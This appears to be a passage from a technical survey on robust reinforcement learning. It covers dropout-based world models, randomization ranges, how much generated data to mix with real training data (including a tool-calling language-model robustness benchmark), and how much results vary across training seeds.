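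Errors can also be so large that they change the task. If a faulty model reversed the direction of the cart's force at a random half of the steps, every push would be as likely to move the cart away from its target as towards it. No policy could do better than never pushing, so a policy trained on this very diverse data would learn to do nothing.

### Dropout's Dream Land

*Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) directly tested this kind of variation using *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network. Each pattern of switched-off parts, called a *mask*, slightly changes the network's predictions, so a single learned model can act as a huge number of different environments.

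Their world model has two parts. A vision network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network then predicts the next list, the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy is a single-layer network that receives the compressed image and the recurrent network's memory. The method works as follows:

1. Record trajectories in the target environment and train the vision network on the images.
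2. Train the recurrent network with dropout, switching off each input and memory unit with a probability of 5%. Keep the same mask for a whole recorded sequence.
3. Train the policy entirely inside the model. Draw a new mask before every step, now with a probability of 10%.
4. Run the finished policy in the target environment with dropout turned off.

The masks never cover the action, because replacing an action with zero could turn it into a different one, such as steering left. An evolutionary algorithm trains the policy over 2,000 rounds. In each round, it tests 64 candidates on 16 episodes each, then produces new candidates from the results. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so one round can involve more than a million masks.

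The main task was CarRacing, in which a policy drives around a track using only images. The recordings came from an expert that acted randomly 10% of the time. The table compares the average return over 100 episodes on the real task for different ways of training inside a model:

| Variation during policy training | Return |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary world model) | 388 |
| Small random noise added to the state | 442 |
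| Large random noise added to the state | 180 |
| Two separately trained models, one chosen per episode | 402 |
| Two separately trained models, one chosen per step | −77 |
| Average prediction over ten masks | −53 |
| None, but dropout used to train the model | −36 |
| New mask at every step | 610 |

For comparison, random actions scored −53 and the expert 885.

The policies improved even though dropout made the model's predictions less accurate. On a version of the task with a fixed reward for each piece of track, the model trained with dropout had a higher error on held-out data than the ordinary one (3.57 against 3.10). Policies trained in the dropout model failed completely when dropout was off. Turning dropout on made the predictions even worse but produced the best policies. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that the dropout masks prevented the policy from exploiting any one set of errors.

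The failed alternatives support this explanation. Averaging over ten masks gives the policy one environment again, with one set of errors to exploit. Switching between two separate models at every step fails instead because each network stores information in its memory differently, so one can't use what the other has stored. A masked network avoids this problem because it has learned to use the same memory under many masks.

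Raising the dropout rate to add variation increased returns only until the rate reached somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. Wellmer and Kwok think higher rates begin to change the task. Applying dropout masks to a model that had never trained with them was also harmful. It gave a return of −43 on the fixed-reward version of CarRacing, compared with 399 for the ordinary model and 625 for the full method.

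On DoomTakeCover, a game about dodging fireballs, the gain was smaller, from 849 to 933. An earlier paper on world models reported a higher score from making the model's predictions more random, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce that score.

The recordings came from the two target environments themselves. The experiments therefore show that varied errors can help a policy transfer from an imperfect model to the environment that model imitates, but not that the policy would cope with a heavier car. Each return also comes from a single selected policy, so the results show little about how much repeated training runs would differ.

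Using dropout only during model training isn't always as harmful as it was on CarRacing. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), randomly hiding sensor inputs or features during training slowed learning at first but gave similar or slightly higher final scores on six tasks, with less variance.

### A new change every step or every episode

Wellmer and Kwok also tried keeping the same mask for a whole episode of policy training. This lowered the return from 933 to 786 on DoomTakeCover, but only from 625 to 601 on the fixed-reward version of CarRacing, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute the advantage of changing masks at every step to having more than a thousand times as many environments. But how often the mask changes also affects whether a policy can learn to adapt.

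Take again the cart whose mass is 0.25, 1 or 4 with equal probability. Memory helped when the mass stayed fixed for an episode, but it is useless if the mass changes at random at every step. The best rule is then F = 0.25(1 − v), which never overshoots even when the cart is at its lightest. The table shows how policies trained in each way perform on a cart that always has mass 1:

| Mass changes during training | Policy | Ten-step return |
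|---|---|---|
| Every episode | With memory | −0.75 |
| Every episode | Without memory | −1.69 |
| Every step | With or without memory | −2.83 |

Per-episode variation is better here because the real cart keeps the same mass. In the spring test on Cha and colleagues' humanoid, torque functions that stayed fixed for an episode also worked better than random forces.

Dropout's Dream Land instead aims to keep the policy from relying on one mask's errors, and changing the mask frequently makes such reliance harder. The policy gains nothing from learning to recognize a mask because it never encounters a masked network outside training. Augmented World Models also draw new factors for every transition, but the policy receives them as input and doesn't have to infer them.

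The environment can also change gradually during an episode. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, varied the length of CartPole's pole and the position of a load on a walking robot and a racing car. Some schedules made the quantity rise and fall smoothly:

c_t = c_0 + A sin(ωt)

Here c_0 is the value at the start of the episode, A is the size of the change and ω sets its speed. Other schedules used steady drift, random walks or sudden jumps. In the tests, the quantity stayed constant throughout each episode, and some values were outside the training range.

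The table compares the best schedule for each task with ordinary training, which kept the quantity constant within each episode. Each score is the average of the middle half of the training runs:

| Task | Hidden from policy: constant | Hidden: best schedule | Given to policy: constant | Given: best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length | 410 | 463 | 429 | 468 |
| Walker, load position | 92 | 131 | 31 | 151 |
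| Racing car, sideways load position | 104 | 592 | −86 | −35 |

The best schedule did better in every comparison, by a very wide margin for the racing car when the load position was hidden. These gains are probably overstated, because Mráz and Biedenkapp tried many schedules and picked the best by its test score. The racing results also come from only five seeds, and the constant-load runs varied greatly.

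Their most useful finding is that the schedules improved robustness without widening the range of states visited during training. They divided each of CartPole's four state variables into 12 intervals, which gives 20,736 cells, and counted the cells each method visited. All methods visited between 6.5% and 6.9% of the cells, with no significant difference between them. The result was the same for the walker.

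Mráz and Biedenkapp think changing the dynamics within an episode keeps the policy from specializing too narrowly. On CartPole, policies trained with constant pole lengths often did well on unusually long poles early in training and then got worse, while most schedules reduced or avoided this decline. They also searched for schedules that change during training. Many of the best ones on CartPole began with constant dynamics and added variation later, but they did not consistently beat the best single schedule.

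### How wide the range should be

A wider randomization range covers more possible machines but spreads the same amount of training more thinly. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 18 simulated control tasks. They trained three algorithms with no randomization and with four ranges for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and link length.

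The effect of widening all five ranges together is easy to underestimate. The last column shows how often all five quantities would fall within the narrow ranges if the simulator drew them independently:

| Training range | Mass, times nominal | Draws within all five narrow ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 100% |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 15% |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 2.7% |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.16% |

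The extensive range for mass is only about four times as wide as the narrow one, but fewer than one simulated robot in 600 is close to nominal in every respect.

Hamed and colleagues tested the policies on 15 robots close to nominal and on 15 that differed more, with masses of 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 times nominal. On the robots close to nominal, narrow randomization often did better than none, and widening the range could reduce the gain. On the more unusual robots, the broad and extensive ranges covered every test condition but did not consistently beat the narrower ranges. In a task of spinning an object with a finger, narrow randomization did well even though all the unusual test conditions were outside its range.

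The best range depended on both the task and the algorithm, and none of the three algorithms was consistently better suited to randomization. Hamed and colleagues conclude that covering the test conditions is not enough, because broader training is also harder. They compared only the best training run for each setting, so their results show what each range can achieve rather than how a typical run performs.

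*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) shows how serious this training difficulty can be. It compared two friction ranges for a simulated cheetah. With friction between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization gave the most robust policy of the methods tested. With friction between 0.1 and 0.9, the randomized policy failed to learn the task well, even though it was tested on exactly the conditions it had trained on. It did worse than adversarial training, in which learned opponents disturb the robot. The paper suggests that a policy can do well on the easy part of a range and neglect the rest.

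*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends testing the policy on both the nominal robot and settings held back from training. If widening the range of training dynamics lowers the nominal score without improving scores on the held-back settings, the extra variation probably does more harm than good.

### More states can make the targets less accurate

Varied dynamics may not help if the policy encounters too few states in each environment. Suppose a memoryless policy trains on a cart of mass 1 that always starts at rest and a cart of mass 1.5 that always starts at velocity 0.5. It can learn to push with force 1 at rest and 0.75 at velocity 0.5, which is the right force for each cart. But it has learned to treat velocity as a sign of mass, so it pushes too gently if the heavy cart starts at rest. Training each cart from both velocities would remove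 the correlation between starting velocity and mass.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem in a small cross-shaped maze. An agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. Once the agent has learned the shortest route, it trains almost entirely on that route, where the colour alone predicts the correct move. A policy trained this way solved all four versions but failed when the colour was new. A policy trained from every arm in every version learned to ignore the colour.

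Covering more states can also cause a problem like the one Sims and colleagues found at the end of MOPO's short rollouts. If random exploration reaches a new state but never tries the action the policy would choose there, the estimated value of that action is little more than a guess, and the training target for the previous step includes it.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested this on Four Rooms, a grid of rooms whose doorways and goal move between versions, and which is small enough to calculate the correct values exactly. When they added some random transitions to the replay buffer of a standard algorithm, performance on new versions improved slightly, but the error in the estimated values increased. In this case, the benefit of seeing more states was slightly larger than the harm from less accurate targets.

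Their method, Explore-Go, is meant to get the benefit without the harm. At the start of each training episode, an exploration policy moves the agent for a random number of steps. The main policy doesn't train on those steps. It then takes over and tries to reach the goal from wherever the agent is. This lets it train from many more starting points, and because it chooses its own actions from there, its value estimates become more accurate.

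In Four Rooms, with 200 training versions, 200 test versions and 20 seeds, Explore-Go improved the performance of two algorithms on new versions. A rival method that explored throughout training visited more combinations of states and actions but generalized less well and had larger value errors. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. The doorways change which moves are possible, but the agent can see them, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a hidden quantity such as mass.

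### Separating variety from quantity

Larger datasets are often more varied, which makes it hard to tell why they help. *WorldAug* (Kabir, He and colleagues, 2026) used two physical robots to collect data automatically. A person first demonstrated how to pick up each of eight objects and put it on a mat. One robot then repeated the task with small random errors in its approach and moved the object to a new place after each attempt. The other robot added and rearranged surrounding objects.

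They trained policies to imitate three sets of demonstrations. The table shows the success rate of a large pretrained policy after further training on each set, with 24 trials per result:

| Training data | Demonstrations | Object in a familiar place | Object in a new place | New place, 11 other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 16 | 25% | 8% | 4% |
| Automatic, varied positions | 184 | 54% | 46% | Not tested |
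| Automatic, varied positions and surroundings | 480 | 100% | 96% | 67% |

The largest dataset was clearly the best, but it was also the most varied. Even with no other objects on the table, it raised success in new places from 46% to 96%. That gain could come from the varied surroundings, the 296 additional demonstrations, or both. Kabir and colleagues point out this problem and propose comparing datasets of equal size. For example, an engineer could train one policy on the 184 demonstrations with varied positions and another on 184 drawn at random from the full 480.

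Such a comparison would still not measure the effect of varied dynamics. The robots changed the positions, lighting and clutter, and the small errors produced more varied behaviour, but the arm and its control delay stayed the same. To measure that effect, the engineer would have to change something physical, such as the weight of the objects, while keeping the number of demonstrations and the range of scenes fixed.

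## How much generated data to mix with real data

An engineer who compares datasets of equal size still has to decide how much of the data to generate. The *synthetic fraction* r is the generated share of the training data. A batch of 128 real and 128 generated transitions has r = 0.5.

### What "ratio" can mean

Papers use the word "ratio" for several quantities, so the same percentage can describe very different mixtures. Suppose an engineer starts with 1,000 recorded transitions from the cart:

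| What the engineer does | Real | Generated | Generated share of dataset | Generated share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 500 generated transitions | 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Adds 1,000 generated transitions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Replaces 500 recorded transitions with generated ones | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adds 9,000, but draws half of each batch from the recordings | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

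Some papers report the ratio of generated to original data, which would be 50% for the first row. If that ratio is σ, the synthetic fraction is r = σ/(1 + σ).

Adding 1,000 transitions and replacing 500 both give r = 0.5, but only replacement discards real data. Engineers accept that loss when real data are slow or expensive to collect. In the last row, the policy trains on each recorded transition nine times as often as on each generated one. The share of generated data in each batch determines how much they influence each update, so r refers to that share from here on.

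A high fraction of generated data is not always harmful. MOPO trains on batches with r = 0.95, and the offline policies that Lu and colleagues trained in Synthetic Experience Replay did well at r = 1.

### How errors grow with the fraction

Many algorithms use the Bellman equation to calculate a target for each Q-value. Suppose every generated transition makes its target too high by b, while real transitions are exact. The average target is then too high by rb. The next state's Q-value also has an error, Δ, which carries over into the target. Training settles when the two sides balance:

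Δ = rb + γΔ, so Δ = rb / (1 − γ)

With b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the learned values are too high by 0.5 at r = 0.5 and by 0.875 at r = 0.875. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to errors that vary between transitions. The shift in value is then the discounted sum of the errors along the trajectory.

A steady bias of this kind can't explain a sudden collapse, because it grows in proportion to r. If it is the same for every action, it doesn't change the policy, since the best action still has the highest value. If instead it raises the estimated values of different policies by different amounts, between 0 and 0.875, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 0.875 worse than the best one. If the correct value is 80, the loss is at most about 1%.

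A collapse is easier to explain if the error feeds on itself. Sims and colleagues found that policies seek out states with overestimated values, which makes the overestimation worse. Suppose the error in a generated target is b + hΔ instead of b. The balance becomes

Δ = rb / (1 − γ − rh)

The table compares the two cases, using h = 0.012 for the second:

| r | Steady error | Error that feeds on itself |
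|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 0.875 | 0.875 | Grows without limit |

The limit of r = 0.83 follows from a value of h chosen only for illustration. With any h below 0.01, training would remain stable even at r = 1. The highest safe fraction therefore depends on the generator, the task and the learning algorithm.

### Steering the generator towards unfamiliar transitions

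Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Generative Replay*, tested several fractions with a diffusion model that they steer towards useful transitions. Their method extends the online version of Synthetic Experience Replay, which generates transitions without steering:

1. Run the policy in the environment and store the real transitions.
2. Train a separate network to predict the next state in a compressed form. Its squared prediction error on a transition is that transition's *curiosity score*.
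3. Train the diffusion model on the stored transitions, with the score as an extra input. Hide the score a quarter of the time, so that the model also learns to generate without it.
4. Choose scores from the most surprising real transitions, and generate new transitions for those scores.
5. Train the policy on batches with a synthetic fraction of r, then return to step 1.

If the cart has mostly travelled at velocities near 1, its few transitions at velocity 3 will probably have high curiosity scores. The generator then produces more transitions like them. This adds diversity in the form of more states from the same dynamics.

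Wang and colleagues also tried steering by other quantities. The table shows average returns over five seeds at r = 0.5, after 100,000 real steps (300,000 for the finger task). REDQ is a data-efficient algorithm that uses no generated data:

| Method | Four-legged walking | Cheetah running | Reaching | Turning with a finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | 497 | 607 | 734 | 521 |
| Generated, no steering | 727 | 729 | 839 | 554 |
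| Steered towards high reward | 510 | 661 | 715 | 541 |
| Steered towards high estimated return | 738 | 779 | 894 | 805 |
| Steered towards high curiosity | 928 | 817 | 915 | 886 |

Steering towards high rewards did worse than no steering on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that high-reward transitions don't teach the policy how to reach the rewarding states. Steering by curiosity worked much better, even though it favours rare transitions, where one might expect the generator to be least accurate. The team checked 10,000 generated transitions against the simulator in each of three environments and found similar errors with and without steering. The advantage therefore seems to come from which transitions the model generated, not from better accuracy.

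They varied the fraction on the four-legged walking task, with three seeds. Every batch contained the same number of real transitions, so this experiment added data and did not replace any:

| r | Real per batch | Generated per batch | With steering | Without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 128 | Starting point | Starting point |
| 0.75 | 128 | 384 | Still learned efficiently | Improved less |
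| 0.875 | 128 | 896 | Failed | Failed |

Steering made r = 0.75 more useful, but both methods failed catastrophically at r = 0.875. Under the steady-bias formula, raising r from 0.75 to 0.875 would increase the error in the values by only a sixth. The cause of the failure is unknown, although a self-reinforcing error would fit the pattern.

The experiment's limit of 0.875 is a poor general limit for two reasons. First, the batch grew from 256 to 1,024 transitions as r increased, so the fraction was not the only thing that changed. Larger batches alone probably don't explain the result, because both methods improved in another test with batches of 1,024, though that test also used larger networks. Second, Wang and colleagues shrank the diffusion models so that both methods would start level with REDQ, and a better generator might have remained useful at a higher fraction.

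Each batch still contained 128 real transitions, but their share fell from a half to an eighth. Adding generated data can therefore dilute the real data even when none of it is removed.

A final test at r = 0.75 combined larger networks, twice as many updates per real step and twice as many stored generated transitions. The steered method improved further, but the unsteered method did worse than it had with either larger networks or more generated data alone.

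### Joining trajectories in both directions

*BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower range of fractions for a generator that produces short trajectories from offline recordings. The paper illustrates the generator's purpose with two rooms joined by a door. The recordings include many states near the door, but every trajectory stays in one room. Generators that work only forwards or only backwards rarely produced a trajectory through the door.

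Their method uses two diffusion models that start from the same recorded state:

1. Pick a recorded state as an anchor, such as one near the door.
2. Generate four states that could follow the anchor and four that could have led to it.
3. Join the two parts at the anchor to make a trajectory of nine states.
4. Fill in the actions with a network that infers the action from two consecutive states, and the rewards with another network.
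5. From each batch of 512 trajectories, keep the 256 that look most like the recordings. Of those, keep the 64 with the highest total reward.

Qing and colleagues define their ratio as generated data divided by original data, so a ratio of 100% means r = 0.5. They tested seven ratios on one Walker2d dataset. The table shows average scores and standard deviations for three offline algorithms (IQL, TD3BC and CQL):

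| Ratio | r | IQL | TD3BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3 ± 7.5 | 80.9 ± 6.0 | 82.1 ± 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 78.7 ± 2.4 | 82.0 ± 5.5 | 84.0 ± 3.1 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 84.2 ± 1.3 | 87.5 ± 1.0 | 83.9 ± 2.0 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 87.6 ± 2.2 | 89.9 ± 1.4 | 84.8 ± 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 88.7 ± 4.5 | 86.7 ± 2.9 | 84.7 ± 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 81.6 ± 5.6 | 86.4 ± 2.7 | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 86.7 ± 2.4 | 83.9 ± 3.3 |

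Qing and colleagues recommend ratios of 30% to 50%, or r between 0.23 and 0.33, and used 30% in all their other experiments. They describe training at 100% as highly unstable, but the table supports this only for IQL, whose standard deviation rose to 10.2. All three algorithms still scored higher at 100% than without generated data, and IQL did worse at 50% than at 20% or 100%. A modest amount of generated data seems to help, but these results don't identify a precise best range.

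The quality of the generated data mattered at least as much as the mixing ratio. When Qing and colleagues removed both filters, TD3BC's score on the same dataset fell from 89.9 to 77.2, and its standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 24.4. With the filters in place, raising the ratio from 30% to 100% lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Across nine locomotion datasets, the full method raised IQL's average score from 79.1 to 85.5 and TD3BC's from 75.1 to 83.5.

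### Changing the fraction during training

The best fraction may change as the policy and the generator improve. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021) concluded from a theoretical analysis that the real share should gradually increase, so r should fall. Its method, AutoMBPO, learns a schedule for MBPO's real share and other settings. AutoMBPO outperformed ordinary MBPO on several simulated control tasks, and its learned schedules agreed with the analysis.

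More recent robot methods raise r instead. Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Walk With Less*, train four-legged robots in a simulator and use a learned model to avoid some of the simulation. Each policy update normally uses 16 simulated steps from each of 4,096 robots. Their method replaces the last few of those steps with the model's predictions. The number of generated steps at iteration i is

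N_s = min(4i/100, 4)

It therefore rises from 0 to 4 over the first 100 iterations, and r rises from 0 to 0.25. The next segment starts from the last simulated state, not the last generated one, so prediction errors can't build up across segments.

The table shows the highest reward reached in 500 iterations, averaged over three seeds:

| Steps per update | Go1 | Go2 | ANYmal-C | ANYmal-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
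| 12 simulated | 13.0 | 25.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| 16 simulated | 33.3 | 33.0 | 18.3 | 12.6 |
| 14 simulated, 2 generated from the start | 33.4 | 34.5 | 19.4 | 12.6 |
| 12 simulated, 4 generated from the start | 9.2 | 33.1 | 11.1 | 7.3 |
| Generated steps increasing from 0 to 4 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 11.6 |

On Go1, using four generated steps from the start was worse than using none. Training collapsed at r = 0.25, far below the fraction at which Prioritized Generative Replay failed. Affonso and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's inaccurate predictions early in training. The schedule avoided the collapse and cut training time by 12% compared with using 16 simulated steps.

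Results on the other robots support the schedule less strongly. Go2 did nearly as well with four generated steps from the start. On both ANYmal robots, two generated steps from the start gave a higher average than the schedule, though results on ANYmal-D varied too much between seeds to show which was better. A small constant fraction may be enough to avoid the problem, but it saves less time. On Go1, it reduced training time only from 4.9 minutes to 4.8, while the schedule reduced it to 4.3.

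These schedules move in the opposite direction from AutoMBPO's, but the settings differ. MBPO starts with few real transitions and accumulates more, so it can rely on them more heavily later. Affonso and colleagues' method discards its data after each update and collects more from thousands of simulated robots. Real data are therefore no scarcer early in training than late, whereas the learned model is at its worst early on.

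Xue and colleagues increase the fraction of generated data as the policy becomes more certain. They train a physical robot arm and generate data by altering its recorded actions, scaling each component by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and adding a little noise. A video model predicts the video that would have resulted, and another network classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

Their schedule uses the policy's *entropy* H, which is high when it spreads its choices over many actions and low when it strongly prefers a few. The weight of the generated data is

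ρ(H) = ρ_max / (1 + κH^p)

where κ and p control how strongly uncertainty reduces the weight. With ρ_max = 0.3 and κ = p = 1, the weight is 0.1 at H = 2, 0.2 at H = 0.5 and 0.3 at H = 0. In practice, Xue and colleagues used a linear approximation and capped the synthetic fraction at 0.30. A second mechanism balances imagined successes and failures, so that the generated data do not make the Q-values too optimistic or too pessimistic.

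Across five tasks, the average success rate was 82%, compared with 56% for the same kind of training without generated data. They tested the two mechanisms separately on a task of inserting a block into a hole:

| Training | Success | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 10,000 |
| No schedule | 61% | 18,000 |
| No balancing | 76% | 12,000 |
| Neither | 86% | 32,000 |
| No generated data | 63% | 40,000 |

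The full method was the best and fastest. Surprisingly, removing both mechanisms gave a higher success rate than removing only one, possibly because the version with neither trained for much longer. The schedule clearly helps when balancing is also in place, but this experiment doesn't show how much it would help alone.

Entropy is also an indirect guide to how far generated data can be trusted, because it measures how certain the policy is rather than how accurate the video model is. A policy can become certain of the wrong action. Affonso and colleagues considered measuring the video model's error during training but chose a fixed schedule to avoid the extra computation and possible instability.

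### When the generated data have different dynamics

The experiments with Prioritized Generative Replay, BiTrajDiff, the four-legged robots and the robot arm all tested policies in the environment the real data came from, so they do not show which fraction of generated data makes a policy robust to new dynamics.

When the generated data have different dynamics, r also controls which dynamics the policy favours. Suppose the real data come from a cart of mass 1, the generated data describe a cart of mass 1.5, and the policy can't observe the mass or remember its last step. The table shows the best rule of the form F = k(1 − v) for each mixture, with its ten-step return on each cart:

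| r | Best k | Return at mass 1 | Return at mass 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.11 | −0.36 |
| 0.75 | 1.36 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| 0.875 | 1.5 | −1.00 | 0 |

Up to r = 0.4, the generated data do not change the best rule. Above r = 0.86, the policy responds as if every cart had a mass of 1.5. No fraction is best for both carts, and an engineer who tested only at mass 1 would conclude that generated data are useless or harmful. A policy that receives the mass as an input avoids this compromise, so the fraction matters most when the policy has no information about the dynamics.

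Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured the effect of such a mixture under changed conditions. They studied language models that answer requests by calling software tools, such as a program that looks up a bank balance. The test has 199 ordinary tasks and 3,522 altered versions, which fall into four groups:

- *Observation*: the request contains typing errors, or the request or tool descriptions are reworded.
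- *Action*: the list of tools includes a duplicate or a similar but wrong tool.
- *Reward*: misleading names or descriptions make it harder to choose the right tool.
- *Transition*: the first call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the model has to try again.

Only the last group changes the dynamics, because the same call from the same state now has a different result. Zhou and colleagues left it out of training, so it tests robustness to unmodelled variation.

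They trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples. One version trained only on altered examples and another on a mixture that was half clean. The comparison model came from earlier researchers who had used the same method on clean examples. Altered examples replaced clean ones, so the three versions correspond to r = 1, 0.5 and 0. The table gives accuracies with 95% intervals. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when its first call failed:

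| Training data | Clean tasks | All altered tasks | Loss when the first call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.8% ± 6.5 | 40.4% ± 1.6 | 31.5 ± 7.1 |
| Half clean | 65.8% ± 6.5 | 46.1% ± 1.7 | 23.2 ± 7.2 |
| All altered | 64.3% ± 6.5 | 46.3% ± 1.6 | 23.1 ± 7.1 |

Training on either altered mixture improved accuracy on the altered tasks by about 6 percentage points, without measurably reducing accuracy on clean ones. It also reduced the loss from failed calls by about a quarter, although neither mixture included failed calls. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. The model trained on clean data made no further call in 47% of its failures, compared with 34% for the model trained only on altered data.

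Going from half altered to all altered training data made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues describe a dose response, in which more altered training data lead to smaller drops in performance. Accuracy with misleading tool names and descriptions fits that pattern, at 18.8%, 29.5% and 31.2% for the models trained with none, half and all of the data altered, but most of the gain came from altering the first half. With reworded or misspelled text, the half-altered model lost more accuracy than either of the others, though the differences were well within the intervals.

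The intervals account only for the limited number of test tasks. Each mixture had a single training run, so repeating the runs could change the small differences between mixtures.

The kind of alteration mattered more than the number of altered examples. In another experiment, two models each trained on 1,881 distinct altered examples, repeated to match the usual amount of training. The model trained without misleading tool names and descriptions had 23.0% accuracy on that group, while the one trained with them had 30.3%, close to the 31.2% of the model trained on about twice as many distinct examples.

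## How far results vary across seeds

Most comparisons of augmentation methods use a few training seeds, and some, like the one in AgentRobustBench, use only one. Some reported gains may therefore be due to lucky seeds.

### Three sources of variation

A policy's score under changed dynamics depends on:

- *The training seed*, which can affect the network's starting weights, the order of the data and the actions tried during training.
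- *The evaluation episode*, because starting states and sensor noise differ between episodes.
- *The test dynamics*, because a policy may handle a heavy cart well and a light one badly.

Running more episodes reduces only the error due to episodes. Suppose an engineer trains n seeds and tests each for K episodes under fixed dynamics. If σ_S is the standard deviation between seeds and σ_E the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, the typical error of the overall average (its *standard error*) is

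√(σ_S²/n + σ_E²/(nK))

The table uses σ_S = 300 and σ_E = 500:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 304 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 143 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 107 |

Testing one policy for 900 more episodes barely reduces the error, while dividing the original 100 episodes among ten policies cuts it by almost two thirds. If the test dynamics are also a random sample, they add an error that shrinks only as the engineer tests under more of them.

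On physical robots, a policy gets different scores even when it is retested under the same conditions. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of policies that imitate human demonstrations on a low-cost arm, includes twelve pairs of tests. In each pair, one saved policy is tested twice on the same ten object placements. A policy that succeeds half the time averages 5 successes in 10, with a standard deviation of 1.6, so scores of 3 and 7 could easily come from the same policy. The study therefore compares both the spread between seeds and the spread between repeat tests with what chance alone would produce.

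### Why policies that match in training diverge

On a cart of mass 1 that always starts at rest, a perfect policy visits only the velocities 0 and 1. Its return doesn't depend on what it would do at any other velocity, so three seeds could produce three different rules that are all perfect in training:

| Rule | Return at mass 1 | Return at mass 1.5 | Return with drag of a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
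| F = 1 − v | 0 | −0.50 | −1.84 |
| F = 1 − v² | 0 | −0.39 | −1.25 |
| F = 1 below velocity 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | −3.33 | −3.19 |

The heavier cart reaches a velocity of 0.67 after one push. The first two rules keep pushing, but the third stops and never reaches the target. In practice, policies also visit nearby velocities as they explore during training, which reduces these differences but does not remove them.

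Real policies vary similarly across seeds. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, two policies trained with the same recipe but different seeds usually missed a ball with their first grasp. One recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, but the other in only 2 of 20.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that learned to turn a peg by dropping it above a hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing, so it was prone to fail on the real robot. Policies from some other seeds transferred more reliably. The researchers trained policies with several seeds, added noise to the policies' actions in simulation, and kept the one that succeeded most often. They report that the success rate under noise correlated well with real-world performance.

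Choosing a seed this way makes sense for an engineer who needs one good policy, but it can distort a comparison between methods if researchers choose seeds by their test scores. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a method whose seeds have a standard deviation of 766 points would gain about 890 points from this selection alone.

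### What the figure after ± means

Papers use the same symbol for different kinds of variation:

| Source | Figure reported with the average | Does it measure variation between seeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Standard deviation across five seeds, after averaging each over 25 or 49 dynamics | Yes |
| Chapman and colleagues | 95% interval for the average of ten policies, each tested on 64 trajectories | Indirectly |
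| Wellmer and Kwok | Standard deviation across 100 or 1,000 episodes of one selected controller | No |

The figure after ± depends on which measure a paper reports. If the average returns of ten policies have a standard deviation of 140, a paper could report ±140 as the standard deviation, ±44 as the standard error or ±100 as a 95% interval. A small figure may therefore reflect only the choice of measure.

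In the fireball game, Wellmer and Kwok report 933 ± 552 with dropout and 849 ± 499 without it. With 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the difference is about 23, so the 84-point gap between these two controllers is far larger than chance variation between episodes would explain. But two controllers trained by the same method with different seeds might differ by just as much.

*GzDRL* (2026) also doesn't show how results vary across seeds. It compares two policies for balancing a pendulum on a quadrotor drone, one trained with fixed parameters and one with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 episodes with randomized parameters, the fixed-parameter policy's reward was 440 ± 176 and the other's was 643 ± 232. The ± values appear to combine variation between episodes and between dynamics. The policy trained on varied parameters had scored lower during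 training, at 398 against 428, so choosing by training score alone would have meant picking the less robust policy.

### Welch's test with five seeds

*Welch's test* compares the difference between two averages with the variation between seeds, without assuming that both methods vary equally. For averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n seeds per method, it calculates

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

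Ball and colleagues used this test to compare their augmented policies with MOPO. Two of their eight comparisons show how it works:

| | HalfCheetah, medium-expert data | Walker2d, medium data |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 1,590 ± 766 | 1,477 ± 337 |
| Augmented World Models | 2,885 ± 432 | 1,614 ± 440 |
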